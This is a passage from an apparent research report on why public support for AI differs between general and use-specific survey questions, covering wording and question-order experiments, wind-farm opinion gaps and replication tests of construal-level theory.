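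This is the closest precedent for recent American opinion on AI, which is gloomy in general but often welcoming towards particular uses. People may be reacting partly to the label "AI" too. But Americans in 1964 had lived with federal programmes for decades, and many received money from one. Far fewer people have knowingly dealt with an AI system that screens job applicants, so support for familiar benefits is a poor guide to how people will judge a use they have to imagine.

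In *The Person-Positivity Bias* (1983), the psychologist David Sears reported another kind of rise. People tend to rate individuals more favourably than the groups they belong to, so a particular politician may be rated higher than politicians as a class. Sears argued that the more something resembles an individual human being, the more people like it, because they see it as more like themselves.

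If that is right, naming a specific use isn't enough to raise support. "AI that screens job applicants" is more specific than "AI" but no more like a person. The bias might help a chatbot with a name and a voice, but this is uncertain because Sears compared individuals with groups of people, and a chatbot is neither. In Pew's 2025 survey, the least popular roles for AI were advising people on faith and judging whether two people could fall in love, which were the roles most like those of a human confidant.

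### From opinion to behaviour: wind farms

Wind power is the usual example of people approving of something in general but opposing it near their homes. In *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (2005), Bell, Gray and Haggett asked why developers had brought only a quarter of contracted wind capacity into operation when about 80% of the UK public supported wind energy. They called this mismatch the social gap and distinguished it from an individual gap, in which one person favours wind power in general but actively opposes a particular wind farm.

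The social gap can exist without anyone changing their mind, because it compares a percentage of people with a percentage of planned capacity. Bell and colleagues offered three explanations. A minority of opponents may dominate planning decisions while satisfied supporters stay at home. Supporters may always have had conditions that the poll didn't cover, such as that turbines should not spoil a valued landscape. The third explanation, the familiar charge of "not in my backyard", is the only one that requires an individual gap. It holds that people may want the benefits of wind power while leaving its drawbacks to others.

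There is some evidence for the first explanation. A 1994 consultation on a wind farm at Carno in Wales drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, a random survey of residents a few miles away found that 74% supported an existing local wind farm and 23% objected. Bell and colleagues were cautious about the comparison, since opposition often fades after a wind farm is built, and the Carno project got permission anyway.

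Bell, Gray and colleagues returned to the subject in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'* (2013) and found that the planning system was less of an obstacle to wind farms than they had thought. More than half of the applications decided between 2004 and 2010 succeeded. The gap was still wide when measured by completed projects, with 201 developments built against 854 applications submitted, although some of the others may have been built later. They concluded that many people were conditional supporters, and that purely self-interested objectors were probably few, if they existed at all. They also added a category for people who defend a particular place because they are attached to it.

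British polling suggests how an apparently large drop can involve little opposition. In spring 2025, 73% of the public supported onshore wind, but only 37% told the UK's energy department, DESNZ (2025), that they would be happy to have a wind farm in their area. Another 31% would not have minded either way, and 18% would have been unhappy. That 18% could all have come from the 27% who did not support onshore wind. Support and happiness are also different measures, as approval and comfort were in the European survey of AI.

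The 2005 study gives a reason not to read a drop in support for AI as hypocrisy. Someone who approves of AI in general but objects to a hiring system may have approved all along only on the condition that people could appeal to a human. The analogy with wind farms is weaker on distance, because a wind farm's local drawbacks fall mostly on its neighbours, and a use of AI such as credit scoring has no neighbours.

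### Matching the question to the behaviour

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) offers a general explanation of why broad attitudes often fail to predict particular acts. Their principle of compatibility holds that an attitude predicts behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of specificity. The two can match on the action, its target, its context and its time. Support for "wind power" matches an objection to one planning application on almost none of these, so it should predict the objection badly. It may better predict a broad pattern, such as how often someone backs renewable energy over many occasions.

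Even a fairly specific opinion can differ from what people do. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of Prothro and Grigg's respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for the office, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. Respondents were asked what the city should allow, not what they would do themselves.

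For AI, the principle implies that a question about using a chatbot for medical advice should predict who will ask a chatbot about a rash better than a question about "AI" would. The principle concerns which people give which answers, so it doesn't explain the gap, which is a difference between averages. Suppose 60% of people approve of AI and 40% approve of its use in hiring. If everyone in the 40% is also in the 60%, the general answer helps predict the specific one despite the 20-point drop. Two questions could also have identical averages even if people's answers to one were unrelated to their answers to the other.

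Local votes on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, are a current example of how opinion can depend on what people are asked about. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers almost everywhere they were on a local ballot, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

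A ballot makes it harder for a small group of objectors to override a contented majority, so that explanation of the wind-power gap is weaker here. But the towns that held votes were probably ones where opposition was already organised, so they can't be treated as representative of the country. The votes were also about buildings and their effects on people nearby, so a question about living near a data center would probably have predicted the results better than any question about AI, general or specific. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day can vote against a data center because of their electricity bill, and that vote doesn't show whether they want AI to read scans or screen job applicants.

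## Experiments on question wording and on what people picture

Pollsters test the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment. They divide a sample at random, give each group a different version of a question and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, they should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so the wording explains any difference in answers larger than chance would produce.

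### Two classic results, and the order of questions

Donald Rugg reported an early example in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said it should not. When they asked a comparable sample whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 46% said it should. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the 16-point difference is a framing effect in the strict sense, and it probably arose because "forbid" sounds harsher.

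Tom Smith described a much larger effect in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987). In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, one random group said whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare". Another group answered the same question about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, a quarter or fewer said the country spent too little on welfare, while almost two-thirds said so about assistance to the poor.

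In *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments* (2013), Huber and Paris found that Americans count different programmes under the two names. If so, part of the roughly 40-point difference arose because the two groups had different programmes in mind.

Earlier questions can also change what a later one brings to mind. For *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences* (1991), Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people in Germany how satisfied they were with their lives and with their marriage or relationship. When the question about life came first, the correlation between the two answers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. When the question about the relationship came first, it was 0.67, presumably because people still had their relationship in mind when they judged their lives.

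But the correlation fell to 0.18 when the researchers announced both questions in a single introduction. People seem to have taken the general question to be about the rest of their lives, to avoid repeating themselves. The correlation between the relationship question and the general one was 0.46 when questions about work and leisure also came before the general one, because the relationship was then only one of several things on people's minds.

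By the same logic, if a poll asks about AI in parole decisions and then about AI in general, the general answers may partly reflect opinion of the parole use. General support would probably fall, because that use is unpopular. But when Schimmack and Oishi reviewed similar experiments on life satisfaction in 2005, they found that question order usually made little difference.

In April 2023, after feedback on one of its polls, YouGov checked whether question order had affected answers about AI. In the original poll of 20,810 US adults, a question about whether AI might end the human race came after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved that question later, dropped another about AI overtaking human intelligence, and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% were at least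 somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov made several changes at once rather than running a split-ballot experiment, so their effects could have cancelled out, but there is no sign that the earlier questions had alarmed people.

### Changing only the label

Researchers often use the term "framing" for two kinds of experiment on the wording of AI questions. Some change only what the question calls the technology. Others go beyond wording by adding a reason to like or dislike it, which gives people something new to think about.

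In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly varied whether a statement said that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management (*General attitudes toward AI*). Overall, 82% agreed, and the differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance. This is a weak test because few people object to careful management of anything. The label could still matter on questions where opinion is more divided.

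*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested labels more thoroughly. In the first experiment, the researchers gave each of 397 people recruited online, most of them British, one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer" or "sophisticated statistical model". With no use named, the label accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed and 36% of the variation in how clearly people could picture it. "Artificial intelligence" received the highest average rating for humanlike qualities such as intentions and beliefs.

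The same people then rated how well the system would do 13 named tasks compared with a human, and this time the label made no significant difference. Ratings for each of the other nine terms were within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale, whereas ratings for forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness were 1.8 points apart. So a label may matter most when people have to imagine the use themselves, as they do with general questions about AI. Another possible reason, suggested by Langer and colleagues, is that the comparison with a human led people to treat every label as "not a human".

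In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work, made by either the system or a human manager. The system or manager either assigned a factory worker to check a machine component or evaluated a call-centre worker from recordings of his calls. Participants then rated how fair this was to the worker, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Who or what decides | Fairness of evaluating the worker | Fairness of assigning the task |
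|---|---|---|
| A manager | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 |

Calling the system a statistical model instead of artificial intelligence raised its fairness rating by about a point when it evaluated the worker. When it assigned the task, it was not rated significantly more or less fair than a human manager under any label, and "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest average of all. A label that makes AI seem fairer in one use may therefore not do so in another.

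The task affected ratings far more than the label did. Ratings of "artificial intelligence" were 2.62 points lower for evaluating the worker than for assigning the task, while ratings of the manager were only 0.16 points lower. Prothro and Grigg's work raised the problem that people who object to AI in some field may be objecting to the field itself. Here, people thought it fair for a manager to evaluate the worker but unfair for a machine to do it, so they weren't objecting to the evaluation itself.

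The term a study uses for a system can affect whether it finds a significant difference in trust. In their second experiment, Langer and colleagues repeated part of earlier research that had found no significant difference in trust between managers and algorithms when they assign work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or either of two other terms.

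Descriptions that make AI sound human may also influence stated support for it. Zhang (2021) writes in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI in human terms. Critics worry that writers encourage this when they describe models as thinking or deciding. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this concern by surveying 815 Americans before and after a reading task.

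Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbot models or recommendation systems. One version of each set described how the systems "think", and the other presented the same facts by describing the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including views on who is to blame for harms, whether AI will replace doctors and whether it is good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 comparisons favoured no effect from the humanlike language, and the other was inconclusive. Years of reading such language could have a larger effect, but answering a single questionnaire is much more like a single reading session.

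### Adding arguments

A fifth group in the same experiment, 97 people, read articles on catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. People also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly moved. The researchers compared readers' answers before and after reading, with no group that read nothing, so a few may have changed their answers because they guessed the study's purpose. Even so, the contrast suggests that people respond much more to what a text tells them about AI than to its style.

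Shorter arguments have smaller effects. YouGov's April 2023 poll also asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for in an open letter. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

When the question gave no arguments, 57% supported a pause. When it mentioned the letter and its warning of profound risks, 61% did. When it also quoted critics who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, 60% did. Each version went to about a third of the 1,000 respondents, so differences of up to about 7 points could be chance, and the wording may still have had a modest effect. But YouGov's earlier poll, taken shortly after the letter came out, used the second version word for word and found 69% support. That is 8 points higher than the same wording got in the later poll, where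 the three versions differed by at most 4 points.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a larger sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many problems, some read one saying that it could spell the end of humanity, some read both, and the rest read neither. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 4.

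Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The hopeful and frightening groups differed significantly, but by only 0.17 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Neither differed significantly from the group that read no sentence. It is a little surprising that a warning about the end of humanity had so little effect, but many people had probably heard it before, at least in films.

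A US experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 participants tested two mock news articles of about 400 words each, one on the benefits of AI and one on its risks. Compared with people who read only a definition of AI, support for developing it was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale among those who read about benefits, and 0.67 points lower among those who read about risks. The comparison is flawed because the survey dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to skip. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, as well as better informed.

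Unlike ordinary poll questions, these longer texts resemble news coverage or the briefing materials in a deliberative poll. People who change their minds after reading them may be responding sensibly to new reasons. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in their review of framing research, treat framing as an unavoidable part of communication. If they are right, a pollster can't remove every frame from a question, but can compare several wordings and report how far the answers differ.

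### The examples that come to mind

According to Charles Lord and Mark Lepper's *Attitude Representation Theory* (1999), people asked about a general category, such as "politicians", call to mind a particular example or image, along with the feelings attached to it, and base their answer on that. On another day they may think of a different example and answer differently, even though their opinion of both examples has stayed the same. In the formula for the gap, this is a change in *w*.

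This has experimental support outside AI. In *Is a Rose Always a Rose?* (1997), Sia, Lord and colleagues asked people on two occasions to name an example of a category and give their attitude to the category as a whole. Attitudes were more stable among people who named the same example both times. The theory also implies that a general attitude will best predict how people treat members of the category who resemble the example they had in mind. If someone pictures ChatGPT when asked about AI, their answer may be a good guide to how they will react to the next chatbot but a poor guide to how they will react to a parole algorithm.

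An example can even push general and specific answers in opposite directions. In *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians* (1992), Schwarz and Bless found that German students who were asked to think about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted particular other politicians more. The disgraced politician lowered the rating of the general category because he belonged to it, but made the other individuals look honest by comparison. Similarly, a widely reported chatbot scandal might lower general support for AI while making AI that reads medical scans look better by comparison. The gap between specific and general support would then become more positive, even though people had learned nothing new about AI that reads scans.

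Before chatbots became popular, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans on what they counted as AI. Respondents saw ten technologies, all of which use AI or machine learning. Among those whose version of the question asked which ones use "AI", 64% picked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri and 56% driverless cars. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging or film recommendations.

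Other respondents saw "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" instead. For nine of the ten technologies, the term affected how many people picked it, according to the statistical tests in *Appendix C* of the same report. Some omissions were carelessness, as only 62% of those who saw "robotics" picked social robots. But if people in 2018 did not think of Google Translate as AI, their answers about AI in general could not have reflected how much they liked it. Naming translation as a use of AI would then have added something popular to what they pictured.

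People's definitions of AI vary in a similar way. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. Some described something that does what humans do, while others described a product of human design, a kind of computation, or a conscious being that acts on its own. The researchers then showed each person a one-sentence definition of AI as a way of finding or processing patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on the idea that AI is conscious.

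Many surveys open with a definition of this kind, which may change the picture of AI they are about to measure. Zhang and Dafoe gave each person a definition with five applications chosen at random from a list of 14, including translation and disease diagnosis. They then asked about support for developing AI, and 41% were in favour and 22% against. Because the examples were assigned at random, comparing support between people who saw disease diagnosis and people who did not would show how much that example affects the general answer.

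Bingaman and colleagues tried to influence what people pictured more directly, by adding images to the sentences. They randomly showed people an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no image. The type of image had no significant effect on support for AI on its own, but it mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with the menacing machines.

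This is a problem for the idea that people's general opinion of AI simply follows whatever image is foremost in their minds, since a picture of the Terminator should then have lowered support by itself. The images may not have replaced what people already had in mind, because a respondent who sees a film robot at the top of a survey knows that the pollster chose it and can think of their own phone instead. The researchers also suggest that people may have been unsure what the images were meant to imply. A proper test of the theory would have to check what people were thinking of when they answered.

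### Why Ipsos and Pew disagreed in 2025

In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 42% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% took the opposite view. In Pew's survey the same year, concern outweighed excitement by five to one. Second Raven, which reports both results, argues that they differ because people had different things in mind when they answered.

The question wording offers simpler explanations. Ipsos asked people to judge products and services, which suggests things they choose to buy or use. Pew asked about a feeling, and people can worry about something they consider worthwhile. Ipsos also asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them.

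Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", is unlikely to be the main reason its result differs from Ipsos's. If Pew had removed that answer and the 38% who chose it had split evenly, concern would still have led by 69% to 29%. Nearly all of that 38% would have had to choose excitement to produce the even division that Ipsos found.

Second Raven put the Ipsos question to its own sample and then held interviews. Most people had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while others mentioned virtual assistants, fitness trackers or medical tools. The larger division was between people who had considered only effects on individuals and people who had also weighed effects on society. In the first group, 10% saw more drawbacks than benefits, compared with 39% in the second.

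If that is right, people picture more than a use. Two people can both think of ChatGPT, but one may picture an email it helped to write and the other the copywriters it might put out of work. Naming a use in the question, such as writing advertisements, would not determine which of these they judge.

This is a company's own study, and it has several weaknesses. Second Raven interviewed people after they had answered, so they may have given reasons to justify their answers. It asked only the Ipsos question, so it can't show that people answering Pew's question think more about society. In its rerun, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, compared with 42% and 41% in the original Ipsos poll. The samples and answer options may have differed. Because the study didn't reproduce the Ipsos result, it is weak evidence for why the Ipsos and Pew results differ.

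The academic and nonprofit studies support parts of the argument better than the whole. Langer and colleagues showed with random assignment that the label changes what people picture, and FrameWorks found wide variation in how people define AI. Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from a far larger sample. None of these studies measured whether what a person pictures makes their general answer favourable or unfavourable, which is what Second Raven claims. Randomly assigning each respondent either the Ipsos or the Pew question, then interviewing all of them, would test that claim.

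### How much of the gap wording can explain

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each effect by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| What the researchers changed | Difference in average rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Label, from "artificial intelligence" to "sophisticated statistical model", for evaluating a worker (Langer and colleagues) | 1.05 of 6 points | 18% |
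| One sentence, from frightening to hopeful (Bingaman and colleagues) | 0.18 of 4 points | 5% |
| Sentence and image together, from frightening to hopeful (Bingaman and colleagues) | 0.48 of 4 points | 12% |
| A 400-word article on risks, compared with none (US experiment, 2024) | 0.67 of 6 points | 11% |
| Task, from evaluating a worker to assigning work, with the label "artificial intelligence" throughout (Langer and colleagues) | 2.62 of 6 points | 44% |

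The top row shows the largest fairness difference between any two labels in that experiment, so a typical change of label will have a smaller effect. For assigning work, the largest difference was only 6% of the scale.

Wording effects of this size are too small to explain why people accept some uses of AI so much more than others. Kennedy and colleagues used the same question and answer options for all ten roles in Pew's survey, yet acceptance varied by 63 points. The short descriptions of the roles did differ, and an unlucky phrase might lower acceptance of a use by several points, but a wording effect would have to be larger than the one for "welfare" to produce a range that wide.

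The average gap, however, is often small. Wording or question order could shift results by a few points, enough to turn Quinnipiac's gap of +1 into a modest drop or a clearer rise, and to explain much of any drop in the European survey. The apparent American rise of 38 points is based on answers given on different scales, and could come entirely from the choice of questions.

Even when the response scale stays the same, naming something specific can change answers for reasons that have little to do with phrasing. Before YouGov mentioned any cause of human extinction in its April 2023 poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. At least 23% must have been worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction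 fallacy, in which people treat a specific event as more likely than the broader one that includes it. The same gap would appear if the general question had not made them think of nuclear war.

Concern averaged about 46% across all nine causes in the poll, 3 points above the general figure. A pollster who had listed only alien invasion, asteroids and infertility would have reported a drop of 12 points. So here too, the choice of list can turn a rise into a drop, even though anyone worried about a particular cause must logically be worried in general.

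In a similar comparison for AI from Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for developing high-level machine intelligence (machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person) was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI. The correlation between the two answers was 0.61, so people's general opinion largely carried over. However, high-level machine intelligence is a kind of AI, not a use of it, and the same people answered both questions.

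None of these experiments randomly assigns people to either a general question about AI or a question about a named use, with both answered on the same scale. Such a split ballot would be simple to run. One group would rate their approval of "AI", and the other would rate their approval of AI for a single use, drawn at random from a long list. If everyone saw the same introduction and answer options, and no earlier questions about AI, the difference between the two averages would be the gap, free of order effects. Each group would need about 1,600 people to detect a 5-point gap reliably.

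A third group could help separate composition from re-evaluation. Its members would answer the general question and then rate, by name, the use they had pictured. Some would repeat their first rating to be consistent, and others would drift for no particular reason. Researchers could estimate the drift by having a random half of the group answer the general question again instead of rating the named use.

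## Experiments on psychological distance

The psychological distance explanation assumes that AI seems closer to people's own lives once a question names a use. The wording experiments, which changed labels, arguments and images, didn't test this assumption. The explanation depends on construal-level theory, which hundreds of published experiments appear to support but which did badly in two recent large replication projects.

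### How distance could change approval

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the theory in *Temporal Construal* (2003), which is mostly about time. They proposed that people think of distant events in terms of a few essential features, especially purposes, and of near events in terms of details and means. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest might think about celebrating the couple's love, and the day before, about what to wear and how to get there.

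In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman treated time as one of four kinds of distance, along with space, social distance (such as how unlike oneself another person is) and hypotheticality (how unlikely an event is). People measure all four from themselves, here and now.

Trope and Liberman suggest that the link between distance and abstraction begins as a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so they get used to thinking about distant events in general terms and keep doing so even when they already have the details. Abstract thoughts also stay useful across more situations. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* that "play some music" makes sense in many more times and places than "play a CD".

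According to the theory, desirability (how good an outcome would be) should matter more when people choose among distant options, and feasibility (how easy it is to achieve) should matter more for near ones, because desirability concerns the purpose of an action and feasibility concerns the means. In one experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, people considered signing up for promotional campaigns that were either likely or unlikely to take place. When the campaigns were unlikely, people were more willing to sign up for the attractive ones and less willing to sign up for the convenient ones.

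Psychological distance could explain why support for AI drops when a question names a use. "AI" with no named use would seem remote, so people would think about what it is for, such as curing diseases or saving work. Naming a use would make AI seem closer, so they would think about how it operates. They might then notice that a hiring system could misread a CV, or that a rejected applicant might have nobody to appeal to. Their support would fall if they liked the purpose more than these details.

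A simple formula shows when this would happen. Let P be how much someone likes the purpose of a use and D how much they like its details, both from 0 to 100. Let λ (lambda) be the share of attention that goes to the purpose, which according to the theory increases with distance. Then:

approval = λP + (1 − λ)D

If naming a use reduces λ from 0.8 to 0.4, approval changes by −0.4 × (P − D), so it drops when P is larger than D and rises when P is smaller. The values in this table are invented.

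| Use | Purpose (P) | Details (D) | Approval when distant (λ = 0.8) | Approval when near (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | 80 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| A companion chatbot for lonely people | 30 | 60 | 36 | 48 |

Someone might dislike the idea of AI replacing human company but see little harm in a program that asks a widower about his day and reminds him to call his daughter. Their support would rise as the use felt closer.

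In one of Trope and Liberman's examples, "helping another person" sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in a New York subway late at night, so the act should seem more attractive from a distance. Their other example should seem less attractive from a distance, because "cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers.

The theory can explain either a drop or a rise in support, so it is easy to fit to results after the fact. It would be consistent with both a drop in Europe in 2021 and a rise in the United States in 2025 if people had come to think worse of AI's purposes in between. To make a prediction that could fail, researchers would have to measure P and D for each use before comparing the general and named-use answers.

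### Specific questions and near questions

A question can be specific without its subject seeming close, and general without its subject seeming remote.

| | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| No use named | AI in your own life this year | AI in a faraway country in 30 years |
| Use named | AI that will screen your next job application | AI that might screen job applicants in a faraway country in 30 years |

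Comparing the two columns shows the effect of distance, and comparing the two rows shows the effect of naming a use. Ordinary polls often change both at once. Quinnipiac's general question was about people's "day-to-day lives", a very near subject. Rutgers asked about AI in parole decisions, which is more specific but remote for anyone who doesn't expect to go to prison. The second question names a use, but it is probably more psychologically distant than the first.

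The opposite can happen when a poll asks about wind power in general and then about turbines near the respondent's home. Something similar would happen if a poll asked about AI in hiring and then about its use by the respondent's own employer. Most questions about specific uses of AI don't say whose employer, hospital or bank would use the system, so respondents have to decide how close it is to them.

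Naming a use adds detail to a question, and that detail alone could make people think more concretely, even if AI seems no closer to them. So a drop in support when a question names a use isn't evidence for the distance explanation. To test that explanation, researchers have to change the distance while keeping the use the same, and check whether people think more concretely about what is near.

### The early experiments and the published record

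In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 activities, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose whether to describe it by its means ("putting a key in the lock") or its purpose ("securing the house"). People who imagined doing the activities next year chose the purpose more often. The two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores vary. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

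Fujita and colleagues tested spatial distance in 2006 with 68 students in New York City. The students imagined moving into an apartment either about 3 miles or about 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles, and then chose descriptions of 13 activities there. The effect was in the same direction (d = 0.55).

Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 later studies of how distance affects abstraction and found an average effect of 0.475 on a scale much like d. The four kinds of distance had similar effects. Researchers with ties to Trope and Liberman found slightly smaller effects than independent laboratories did (0.469 against 0.482), so the founders' enthusiasm for the theory doesn't explain the result.

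An average of published studies can overstate an effect, because small studies give erratic results and those that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published. Soderberg and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method that estimates how many studies are missing. It added 39 studies, which lowered the average effect to 0.299. They doubted the correction was reliable when studies differ as much as these did, and noted that imprecise measures could have made the original estimate too low.

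Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with newer statistical methods. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* that the corrected estimate was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced. The two corrections used almost the same evidence but gave very different answers because they depend heavily on assumptions about unpublished studies. New experiments avoid the problem if journals agree to publish them before anyone knows the results.

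### A test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues ran their study on that basis. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions randomly assigned participants to one of four experiments and provided usable data from 11,775 people, mostly students. Two experiments closely repeated the 1998 and 2006 studies, and the other two adapted the same method to social distance and likelihood.

All four used the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire from the original studies. The full version lists 25 activities, and a person's score is the number of times they choose the more abstract description. In the table, a positive effect means people chose the more abstract description more often in the distant version, as the theory predicts. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

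| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A home just outside one's own city | A home near a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
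| Social | Someone similar in age, gender, education and interests | Someone different in all four | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance would not easily explain, and it was less than a tenth of the original size. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. The median study in the earlier literature had 70 participants, but Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,927 to detect a difference this small four times out of five.

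The result for social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicted, but it turned out to come from how positive the descriptions were. In a pretest, people rated the abstract descriptions as more positive than the concrete ones. "Securing the house", for example, sounds more admirable than putting a key in a lock. Participants seem to have given nicer descriptions to the person who resembled them. When the researchers controlled for positivity, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006. The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, and hardly changed the other two.

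The questionnaire can detect a change in thinking. In an earlier test, researchers directly asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, and scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations. But the questionnaire measures only whether people think about why someone does something or how they do it. The theory also covers other kinds of abstraction, such as sorting things into broad categories, and distance could affect those more.

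The other large project covered more methods. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a psychology conference presentation, reports replications of 20 randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, which is roughly a d below 0.2. The audit therefore doesn't rule out somewhat larger effects than the 78 laboratories found.

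### The case for the defence

The journal that published the multilab test also published a critical reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. The reply's main objections are that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive things sounded.

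Some of these objections do little to weaken the overall result. A large share of participants, about 17%, failed a question on what they had been told to imagine, but Calderon and colleagues found almost the same effects after excluding them. The effect of time stayed at 0.08, though its confidence interval then just included zero. The effects also did not differ detectably between languages or countries, or between people tested online and in a laboratory. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, the laboratories that used the original English should have found it.

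The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to settle. In a separate check, people rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (a difference of 0.98 standard deviations), and the differences for the other three kinds of distance were larger. But according to the reply, these checks did not test the actual manipulations. In the check on time, for example, people rated how distant "something taking place tomorrow" felt. Someone may rate next year as distant and still forget about it while choosing a description of brushing their teeth.

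The reply also presents a reanalysis of some of the multilab data and a new replication study, both of which found an effect of time. The multilab test found a small effect of time too, so the remaining dispute is about how large the effect is and how far it extends. In the multilab data, five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction, so a different selection of activities could noticeably change the total.

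Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises problems of design and measurement. It recommends better ways of revising theories as evidence accumulates, and advises against declaring this one a success or a failure. Psychologists can reasonably wait for more evidence, but anyone using the theory now to explain opinions about AI needs an effect large enough to matter for the kinds of distance that naming a use is likely to change.

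Time is probably the least useful of the four kinds of distance here, because a phrase like "AI that screens job applicants" doesn't specify when the screening will happen. Naming the use is more likely to change whether people expect to encounter it themselves. That expectation involves likelihood and social distance, and the multilab test found no sign of the predicted effect for either.

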